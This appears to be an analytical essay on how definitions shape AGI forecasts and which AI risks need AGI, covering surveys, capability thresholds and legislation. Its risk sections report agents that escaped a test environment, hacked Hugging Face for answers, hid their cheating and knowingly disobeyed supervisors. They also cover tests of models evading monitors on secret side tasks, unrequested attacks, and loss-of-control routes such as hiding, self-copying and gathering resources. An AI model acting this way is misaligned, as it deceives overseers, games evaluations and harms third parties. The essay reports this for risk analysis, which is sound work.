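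Some of the criteria still require judgement. The Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest, last took place in 2019, and Metaculus' question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* resolved as "ambiguous". In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute conversations took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. It is debatable whether their test was "of the type" that would have won the medal. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies as weakly general, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses will decide by majority vote.

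A forecasting question with four tests resolves only when a system has passed all of them, so one awkward test can delay resolution by years. If each test had an 80 per cent chance of being passed by the end of 2027, and the results were independent, the chance of all four being passed by then would be 41 per cent.

The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) argues that checkable criteria probably make forecasting sites' dates earlier than those from surveys, because narrower requirements are easier to meet. That is probably right overall, but requiring success at an obscure game or on a test with a faulty answer key makes the date later.

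### Wording and beliefs about progress

We can measure the effect of wording by asking similar people different questions at the same time, and changes in what people believe about AI by asking the same question at different times. Metaculus's records allow a rough version of both comparisons. In February 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus's question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. Later records also give medians for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020).

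| Date of record | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4 years 2 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

If mostly the same people answered both questions, the gap in each row mainly reflects the wording. In October 2026, the harder tests added about three years to the forecast. If the criteria stayed the same, the wording can't explain the changes down each column. Between July and October 2026, the median for the first general AI system moved earlier by two years, and OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in that period may have been one reason. The same median had moved later by three years between February and October 2025, so forecasters don't always revise their dates in the same direction.

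Forecasts for a single question can span a wider range than the gap between the forecasts for two different questions. The middle half of the forecast for the first general AI system covers eight and a half years. That range combines each forecaster's own uncertainty with disagreement among forecasters, so some of it would remain even if everyone agreed.

In the forecast for weakly general AI, a quarter of the probability fell on dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some forecasters may not have updated their answers. Others could reasonably think a qualifying system already existed, because the question resolves to the date when someone first described the system publicly, even if the judges recognise it later.

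### High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour

Wording has its most striking effect in surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts runs these surveys. It asks some participants about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

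Taken literally, full automation can't come later. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could do every occupation too. Yet researchers have consistently given much later dates for it:

| Year of survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
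| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2023 figures come from the answers of 2,778 researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024). The latest survey is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the survey's organisers asked the questions in December 2024 and can't fully explain the 56-year gap. The answers therefore predate most of the systems that people now call AGI. About one in ten of those invited replied, and the organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

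One explanation for the gap is that the questions bring different things to mind. "Every task" is abstract, and an AI researcher may think mainly of tasks at a computer. The participants asked about full automation had first estimated dates for particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, so they had probably begun to think about hard cases. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans showed in 2004 that people expect a task to take longer after they list its parts. Researchers may likewise predict later dates when they think about the economy one occupation at a time.

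Sarma and colleagues explain the gap differently, saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey question is about when machines "could be built", so the definition could be met even if every employer chose to keep its human staff. Sarma and colleagues also describe high-level machine intelligence at one point as the ability to do most professions as well as a typical person. That definition comes from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom and is much easier to meet. If the 2023 survey had used it, a long gap would have been reasonable, because "most professions" leaves out the hardest ones.

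Since the literal definitions can't justify the gap, at least one set of answers must be a poor guide to what researchers would think after comparing both questions. Averaging the two dates would not show which. Changes in the answers to a single question are easier to interpret. Between 2022 and 2024, the median for high-level machine intelligence moved 18 years earlier and the median for full automation moved 66 years earlier, so researchers came to expect faster progress under either wording. In each of the last three surveys, researchers expected full automation to take roughly four times as long as high-level machine intelligence. If that pattern holds, the wording multiplies the time that researchers expect instead of adding a fixed number of years, though three surveys are too few to be sure.

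Forecasts also depend on the form of the answer. Some participants gave the year by which a milestone would have a certain chance of being reached, such as 50 per cent, and others gave the chance of reaching it by a certain year. Sarma and colleagues report that such differences in framing can move the estimate by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

Researchers then have to combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each participant gives only a few pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement. For example, if three people's medians are 2030, 2040 and 2100, the middle one is 2040 but the average is about 2057.

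### A demanding definition with a condition

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, used a more detailed definition in 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI has to meet three requirements:

- It is commercially available.
- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
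- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

A system that beat nearly everyone at law, accounting and programming but was only an average translator would not meet the definition. An excellent system that its developer kept for internal use would not meet it either.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked its panel how likely it was that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. The median expert said 80 per cent. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. The superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave a median of 2047 on the same assumption.

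Someone who quotes 2050 without the condition makes AGI sound more likely by then than the experts think it is. The overall probability of AGI by a given year *t* is:

$$P(\text{by } t) = P(\text{before } 2100) \times P(\text{by } t \mid \text{before } 2100)$$

For 2050 this gives 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. The overall probability reaches 50 per cent when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 per cent. Interpolating between the figures for 2050 and 2065 puts that in about 2057. These results are approximate, because there may be no single expert who holds all the median views.

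The forecast is also about what the panellists will say, which may differ from what is true. They could recognise AGI years after it arrived, or declare it too early. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had presented the experts' forecast that 23 per cent of panellists would choose a "rapid" progress scenario as a 23 per cent chance of that scenario in an earlier report. It corrected the wording after readers objected.

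### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios and forecasts about advanced AI, forecasts when a much narrower milestone, the "automated coder", will arrive. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The test compares what the AI could do without the engineers with what the engineers could do without the AI. A tractor would fail a similar test on a farm because it does far more work than a labourer but none without a driver.

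Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published that August, the group describes its forecasts as slightly earlier still. In November it published another update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists among its references. An intelligence explosion is a different milestone from an automated coder, so the 2027 date can't simply replace the earlier forecasts.

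AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) produces separate dates for an automated coder and for superintelligence. The group's forecasters can therefore expect an automated coder soon without expecting AGI, by anyone else's definition, in the same year.

### The forecasts compared

| Milestone | Short definition | Who answered | When | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Four tests, including an Atari game | About 1,800 Metaculus forecasters | October 2026 | None | September 2027 |
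| Automated coder | Worth more to an AI company than all its software engineers | Daniel Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | None stated | Mid-2028 |
| First general AI system | Four harder tests, including assembling a model car | About 1,900 Metaculus forecasters | October 2026 | None | November 2030 |
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | AI researchers (2,778 in the whole survey) | October 2023 | Science continues undisrupted | 2047 |
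| High-level machine intelligence | Same | AI researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | December 2024 | Same | 2042 |
| Full automation of labour | Machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply | AI researchers (2,778 in the whole survey) | October 2023 | Same | 2116 |
| Full automation of labour | Same | AI researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | December 2024 | Same | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | Beats the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at limited cost | Panel of experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree before 2100 that it exists | 2050 |
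| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | Same | Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047 |

Averaging these dates would not give a meaningful forecast, because they are for different events. The midpoint between weakly general AI in 2027 and full automation in 2098 is about 2063, which is not a prediction of when either will happen.

The order of the forecast dates also doesn't reliably show which definition is harder. High-level machine intelligence covers physical work and has to be cheaper than people, so a system that achieved it would almost certainly be capable enough to meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. Yet AI researchers' median forecast for it was 2042, earlier than the panel's 2050, even though they answered more than a year before the panel did. Differences in who was asked, the conditions and how each question was asked must have outweighed the difference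 in difficulty. The panel's definition also requires a system to be on sale, whereas the researchers only had to consider whether machines could do the work. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity in American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, although software can spread much faster.

In October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was that superintelligence would arrive 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding 28 months to September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, which is ten months before the median for the first general AI system. The forecasters don't necessarily believe that superintelligence will come first. Only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, and adding the medians of two uncertain quantities doesn't generally give the median of their sum.

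Some sites report a mean instead of a median. Manifold's copy of the question about the first general AI system gave an "expected" date of 2036. Means tend to be later than medians when a few possible dates lie far in the future. For example, if 2028, 2030 and 2080 were equally likely, the median would be 2030 and the mean 2046.

One person can consistently hold several of the dates in the table. Suppose a roboticist expects a model to pass the tests for weakly general AI in 2027. She expects an automated coder in 2028, because a computer can check whether code works, and a robot that can assemble the Ferrari in 2030. She could still expect the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI only in 2050, because a single desk job that is hard to automate would be enough to delay it. She might expect full automation of labour in 2098 if she thought cheap robots would need many decades to match the best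 plumbers and nurses. But then she could not also expect high-level machine intelligence in 2042, because that would require machines to do the tasks in those jobs better and more cheaply than people.

### Disagreement under identical wording

Forecasters would still disagree if they all used the same definition. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts found that individuals disagreed a lot even when they answered the same question. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

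In October 2026, the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, defining AGI for all of them as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news article, 22 per cent thought AGI already existed, 24 per cent expected it within two years, 19 per cent expected it in three to five years and 4 per cent thought it was impossible. The sample was small, and some of this disagreement could still be about meaning, because researchers may have interpreted "a wide range" differently.

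More precise questions reduce that problem, but experts still disagree. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent or more, while another quarter put it at 30 per cent or less. The question doesn't use the term "AGI", so hardly any of that difference can come from what the term means.

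The institute's 2026 survey also asked when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. The survey also asked how long the tasks AI could complete at that success rate would be by the end of 2026, and the three groups' medians were between 3 and 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. This already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year and nearly matched the experts', and a better definition could not have prevented progress from outpacing the forecasts.

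The forecasters also disagree about what further progress requires. In the Cybernews survey, 52 per cent of the researchers thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 19 per cent thought current methods were enough and 26 per cent thought they might be. Someone who thinks AGI requires a discovery that nobody knows how to make has good reason to forecast a later date than someone who thinks improving current methods will be enough, even if they define AGI the same way.

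## Which risks depend on AGI or superintelligence

Some of the dangers that people associate with AGI require much less than AGI, so someone who expects AGI in 2050 may still have good reason to worry about AI in 2027. We can check how far a risk depends on the definition of AGI by looking for the weakest set of abilities that could cause it. If a system could have those abilities without meeting any definition of AGI, we don't have to settle the definition before taking the risk seriously.

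### The weakest abilities that would suffice

A system could help someone make a biological weapon even if it can't do much else. It only has to give accurate guidance on that one subject to a person who has a laboratory, some training and the intention to cause harm, but lacks an expert's knowledge. A specialised program that designs proteins might help an expert even if it can't process English.

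A cyberattack can require even less. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and disrupted thousands of them, a large part of the internet at the time. The program had no general intelligence. AI can make attacks worse by finding unknown flaws and changing its approach when an attack fails, but these are still abilities in one field.

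AI could cause mass job loss without being able to do anyone's whole job. Suppose AI doubles the amount of work each accountant can do, and cheaper accounting raises demand by half. Employers then need only three-quarters as many accountants. If this happened in many large occupations within a few years, unemployment could rise sharply, even if each occupation used a different narrow system. Holden Karnofsky's term "transformative AI" suits this risk better than "AGI", because it means AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. CeSIA's *Intelligence*, a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, points out that the term isn't tied to any particular level of performance or breadth.

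People displaced by machines have usually moved to work that machines could not do, so most jobs would be permanently lost only if machines took over the new work as well. That ability comes close to what OpenAI's charter means by AGI, although it could be spread across many separate systems.

"Loss of control" covers events of very different sizes. An agent that gets around one restriction for an afternoon is out of control in a minor sense, and it may need only one trick to do so. To stay out of control while people tried to stop it, a system would probably have to hide its actions, copy itself to other computers, obtain money or computing power, and carry out a plan lasting months. It would not need skills unrelated to these tasks, such as writing good poetry or surpassing the best chemists in their field.

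Developers already test for some of these abilities. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) describes tests of whether a model can secretly carry out a harmful side task while doing an assigned job. On one test, when an automated monitor could not read the models' reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 49 per cent of the time and the smaller Haiku 5.5 only 6 per cent. Haiku scored lower partly because it often declined to try, so the test measures willingness as well as skill.

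People could also lose control gradually, without any AI hiding anything, if governments and companies came to rely on AI for so many decisions that they could no longer manage without it. For this to happen, AI would need only the abilities of a competent administrator.

Human extinction is much harder to cause than a large number of deaths, because some people live on remote islands or spend months in submarines. Even so, an AI system with only narrow abilities might be enough to cause it. If people were one step away from being able to make a weapon that could kill everyone, a system that supplied only that step would enable them to make it. Nobody knows whether such a weapon is possible.

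To outlast humanity, machines would need far broader abilities. People run the mines, power stations and chip factories that computers depend on, so the machines would have to run them instead. Together they would need at least the breadth that many definitions of AGI require, plus the physical skills that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out of their definition. A machine that wasn't trying to survive wouldn't need these abilities.

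| Risk | Weakest abilities that would suffice | What else it takes | Is AGI or ASI needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Accurate guidance on one subject | A person with intent, materials and a laboratory | No |
| Cyberattack | Spreading through a known flaw | Badly defended computers | No |
| Mass job loss | Cheap competence at many tasks in large occupations | Fast adoption, and too little growth in demand | No, but a permanent loss of most jobs needs something close to AGI |
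| Loss of control, brief | Getting past one restriction | Access to tools or networks | No |
| Loss of control, lasting | Hiding, copying itself, obtaining resources and planning, or competent administration | Weak monitoring, or growing dependence on AI | No, but the first route needs a fairly broad system |
| Human extinction | Possibly one missing step towards a weapon | A person or machine that uses it | No, but machines that outlast us need something close to AGI with physical skills |

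None of these risks requires superintelligence. It would make most of them more likely, but only if intelligence gives a machine power.

### From intelligence to power

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether Donald Trump was therefore the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition "Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived."

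If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Patel observes that physicists don't run the world. He thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate, not because he is the best planner on Earth. Patel accepts that an AI could have a politician's skills and drives, but he doubts that training models to write code will give them much power.

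The example of Stalin is less damaging to Legg and Hutter's definition than Patel suggests. In 1916 Stalin was an exile in Siberia with hardly anyone to command, and twenty years later he ruled the Soviet Union. His intelligence can't have grown nearly as much as his power. The definition concerns what an agent could achieve in many environments, and in most of them it would have no army. To compare two people's intelligence by what they achieve, we have to give them the same resources.

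But this defence of the definition supports Patel's main point. If a fair comparison of intelligence has to hold resources equal, we can't predict from a high score alone who will win when resources are unequal.

Patel's observation about physicists is weaker evidence, because intelligence can help a great deal in gaining power even if charisma, ambition and luck decide which of many intelligent people gets it. One of his readers made this point by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. *Intelligence as privilege escalation* suggests that much of charisma may also be a kind of intelligence. A machine that surpassed people only in science might lack charisma, but Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence includes social skills.

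Patel also distinguishes individuals from groups. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain had many people like him and built an empire. Patel cites Garett Jones's work on national IQ. A country's average IQ correlates with its success much more strongly than a person's IQ correlates with income. The national figures are hard to interpret because rich countries have better schools, which raise test scores. Patel infers that automated firms will outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, rather than one AI outthinking us all.

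A reply to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum questions the contrast between one AI and many firms, because many copies of one model can work together. A single AI might then be more like Britain than like Trevithick.

A risk argument therefore has to cover more than the system's intelligence. The system needs resources, since even a brilliant model can't do much on one slow laptop. It needs access to what it would affect, such as a bank's network or a laboratory. It needs cooperation, either from other copies of itself or from people it pays, persuades or deceives. It also needs enough time to act before people notice and respond.

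Patel's automated firms show how time can matter more than cunning. Suppose they start with 1 per cent of the world's output and grow by 30 per cent a year, while everyone else grows by 3 per cent. After about twenty years they would produce more than half of the world's output without having outwitted anybody. People would have those two decades to respond, but they would also have a reason not to, because the firms would be making their owners rich.

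### Krakovna's proposal

In 2023 Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, proposed using "capabilities" or "competence" instead of "intelligence" when discussing catastrophic risks. The word "intelligence" makes people think of consciousness and human feelings, neither of which a dangerous machine needs. It also suggests skill at mathematics more than skill at politics, though political skill may be more dangerous. And critics can always say that a machine's latest achievement doesn't show true intelligence. CeSIA adopts her approach on the grounds that a system capable of manipulation or deception is a risk however it acquired the ability.

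Her proposal does remove some disputes, such as whether a program really understands money, because a program that empties a bank's accounts does the same harm either way.

But "capable" on its own is vague in much the same way as "intelligent", because calling a system "highly capable" doesn't specify what it can do or how well. Krakovna suggests replacing "superintelligence" with "superhuman capabilities", but even a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic. A useful claim about capability needs a task and a threshold, such as finding a previously unknown flaw in a web browser within a day, without help, in at least one attempt out of ten.

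CeSIA tries to be more exact by using the two dimensions of Morris and colleagues' scheme, performance and generality. It suggests that a system with 90 per cent performance on 30 per cent of tasks may need different precautions from one with 60 per cent performance on 70 per cent of tasks. This is better than waiting for a single AGI threshold, but the percentages don't show which tasks the system can do. A system that was superhuman at 1 per cent of tasks would be harmless if those tasks were all board games, but might be very dangerous if they included virology.

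A list of capabilities can also make dangers look easier to avoid than they are, because a reader may assume that a company could leave out an ability such as deception and keep the rest. Krakovna expects these abilities to arrive together. A model that can predict what a customer believes, to explain something clearly, can use the same prediction to mislead her. This is a claim about how abilities are related, much like the claims psychologists make about g, and a list of separate capabilities can't express it. Naming the capability is the better way to describe a danger, but asking whether developers can have the useful abilities without the dangerous ones raises the older question about general intelligence again.

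### Thresholds for particular dangers

AI companies use capability thresholds to decide what precautions a model needs. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a level called "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human intervention.
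- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. On 1 September it decided that Astra was its first model to do so. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of known flaws, but it might have learned about them in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra discovered two unknown flaws while taking it. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system.

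These results are impressive, but OpenAI still had to judge where the threshold lies, because one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. It made that judgement without first deciding whether Astra was AGI.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make known weapons. *CB Threat Models* gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of that background. CB-2 concerns new weapons. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, all released in September or October 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

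CB-1 specifies whom the model helps and with what, so it is much clearer than "dangerous AI", but applying the word "significantly" still takes judgement. Exact wording matters for CB-2 too. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold used to focus on a model's assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that made a team of experts much faster without replacing any of them might have met the old wording and would probably not meet the new one.

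In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* warned that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic said this decision was much less clear than for earlier models. A reader who knew only that Mythos 5 had been judged below the threshold would have missed the warning.

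Testing also takes a lot of work. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the public evidence about the later Mythos 5.1, points out how much Anthropic's decision depended on studies with human participants and experts. Anthropic used only automated tests for Haiku 5.5, since other models were already more capable. That saves time, but it makes the decision about Haiku depend on the earlier decisions about the larger models.

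### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand agents escaped containment and hacked the company to find answers to the test, tried to hide their cheating, and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) differs slightly, finding that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part and that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored.

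People disagreed about whether such systems were AGI. Chen and colleagues had declared in February that machines already had general intelligence, but definitions that require human reliability or long-term memory would probably have excluded the agents. Classifying them either way would not have helped Hugging Face. The agents could find flaws and coordinate with one another, and they had a way out of the test environment, so they did not need broader abilities such as skill in law or the capacity to learn a trade.

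The agents in the incident would not have counted as a danger under OpenAI's highest threshold either. The first model that OpenAI rated Critical was Astra, which was not involved, so none of these agents had that rating. The threshold marks a level of ability at which very severe harm becomes possible, and smaller harms can start well below it.

The incident also depended on what the agents tended to do, which a capability threshold doesn't measure. OpenAI later simulated the test and planted tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went after them in 56 per cent of the tests when it had no production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI calls Astra its best-aligned model so far. But a model that behaves well in one set of tests may not in another. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a different simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. An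 early version of Astra carried out an attack that nobody had requested in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026).

One step in the arguments that machines could take over or wipe out humanity is that capable agents will sometimes break rules to achieve a goal without anyone asking them to. A break-in at one company is much better evidence for this step than for the conclusion, which it supports only weakly. Anthropic's own models had also misbehaved in cybersecurity tests, and in August the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by unintended behaviour from "very low" to "low".

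### What campaigners and governments mean

The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. Senate Legislative Counsel (2026) quoted this demand in a draft bill. The letter describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This description works for current systems, since GPT-6 Astra clearly doesn't qualify, but it would be harder to apply to a ban on development. A company can't know exactly what a large training run will produce, and by the time tests show that a model is superintelligent, the company has already developed it.

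*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, avoids that problem, but the first part of its definition of artificial superintelligence is closer to most definitions of AGI. It covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Chen and colleagues could argue that this already includes several products on sale. The second part covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This describes the danger directly, but no safe test could prove that a system can disempower humanity. Examiners would have to test for parts of the task, such as hacking or evading shutdown, and the bill's summary doesn't specify which parts would be enough.

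The bill would also pause work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026). This limit is far easier to check. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations by multiplying a model's parameters by the number of words and word fragments in its training text, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion fragments would need 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the limit. With 20 trillion fragments, it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵, just over the limit. The two models would be almost equally dangerous, and a better training method could produce a stronger model that stayed under the limit.

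The US government has made "superintelligence" a much broader term. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains that, for now, the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. Under U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, that covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, which includes spam filters. The White House said it changed the term because modern systems far exceed what people imagined when the old one came into use, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), but the new name gives no more information about those systems than the old one did.

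The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition, which only Congress could put into law. In November Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, would make the term mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). If so, a company's report to investors could use "superintelligence" to describe software that recommends films.

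Also on 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its title, its commitments concern companies that train and deploy "frontier models", which usually means the most advanced models available. The accord calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. One aim is to prevent models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, and an auditor can test for this without a theory of intelligence. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't specify a common method of testing.

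The United States and China agreed in the same month to hold talks about AI. The US called them a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026), while a Chinese statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026). Diplomats can start talks without an agreed definition, but they would need one if they agreed to limit or inspect particular systems.

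The European Union's AI Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" without comparing it to humans, as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition is also vague, but under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, a model generally qualifies if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk" and imposes stricter duties, though a company can try to rebut the presumption.

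| Wording | What it covers | Can anyone apply it to a real system? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | AI that far outperforms everyone at essentially all cognitive tasks | Yes for clear cases, but hardly before training ends |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, first part | AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks | Disputed for the best current models |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, second part | AI able to disempower humanity | Only indirectly, by testing parts of the task |
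| US executive order | Anything the law already calls AI | Yes, but it includes spam filters |
| White House accord | "Frontier models" | Yes for the leading models, but it sets no boundary |
| US–China dialogue | Left open | No, though talks don't require it |
| EU AI Act | Models that can do a wide range of tasks | Yes, with the help of the guidelines |

### Whether to use a broad term

A broad term can cover dangers that nobody has foreseen. In the 1930s manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators partly because, unlike earlier coolants, they weren't flammable or very poisonous. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that they could damage the ozone layer. A law that listed only the known dangers of coolants would have allowed them. Similarly, an AI law that covered only biological weapons and hacking would not cover a new kind of danger.

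People who warn about superintelligence also argue that we can predict it would defeat us without knowing how, just as we can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without knowing which moves she will play. This is a fair point about skill, but chess players start with the same pieces. A grandmaster with only her king can't win, so the prediction about superintelligence still depends on what resources the machine would have.

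Broad terms can also miss known dangers. A program that only designs proteins is not a general-purpose model or a superintelligence, but it might help someone make a weapon more than a chatbot that can discuss anything would. Broad terms also cover many systems that pose no serious threat, and a company that dislikes a rule can dispute for years whether its model is general enough for the rule to apply. Waiting for agreement that AGI has arrived would not have helped against the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

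Governments can use broad and specific terms for different purposes. A measure of training or breadth is an easy way to decide which models to examine, and it can cover systems whose dangers nobody has thought of yet. Results on specific abilities, such as finding software flaws or guiding a novice through dangerous work, are a better basis for deciding which models to restrict. Realists and pluralists about intelligence could both accept that arrangement. Narrow tools such as protein designers would still need their own rules, because they would never qualify for examination under a test of breadth.
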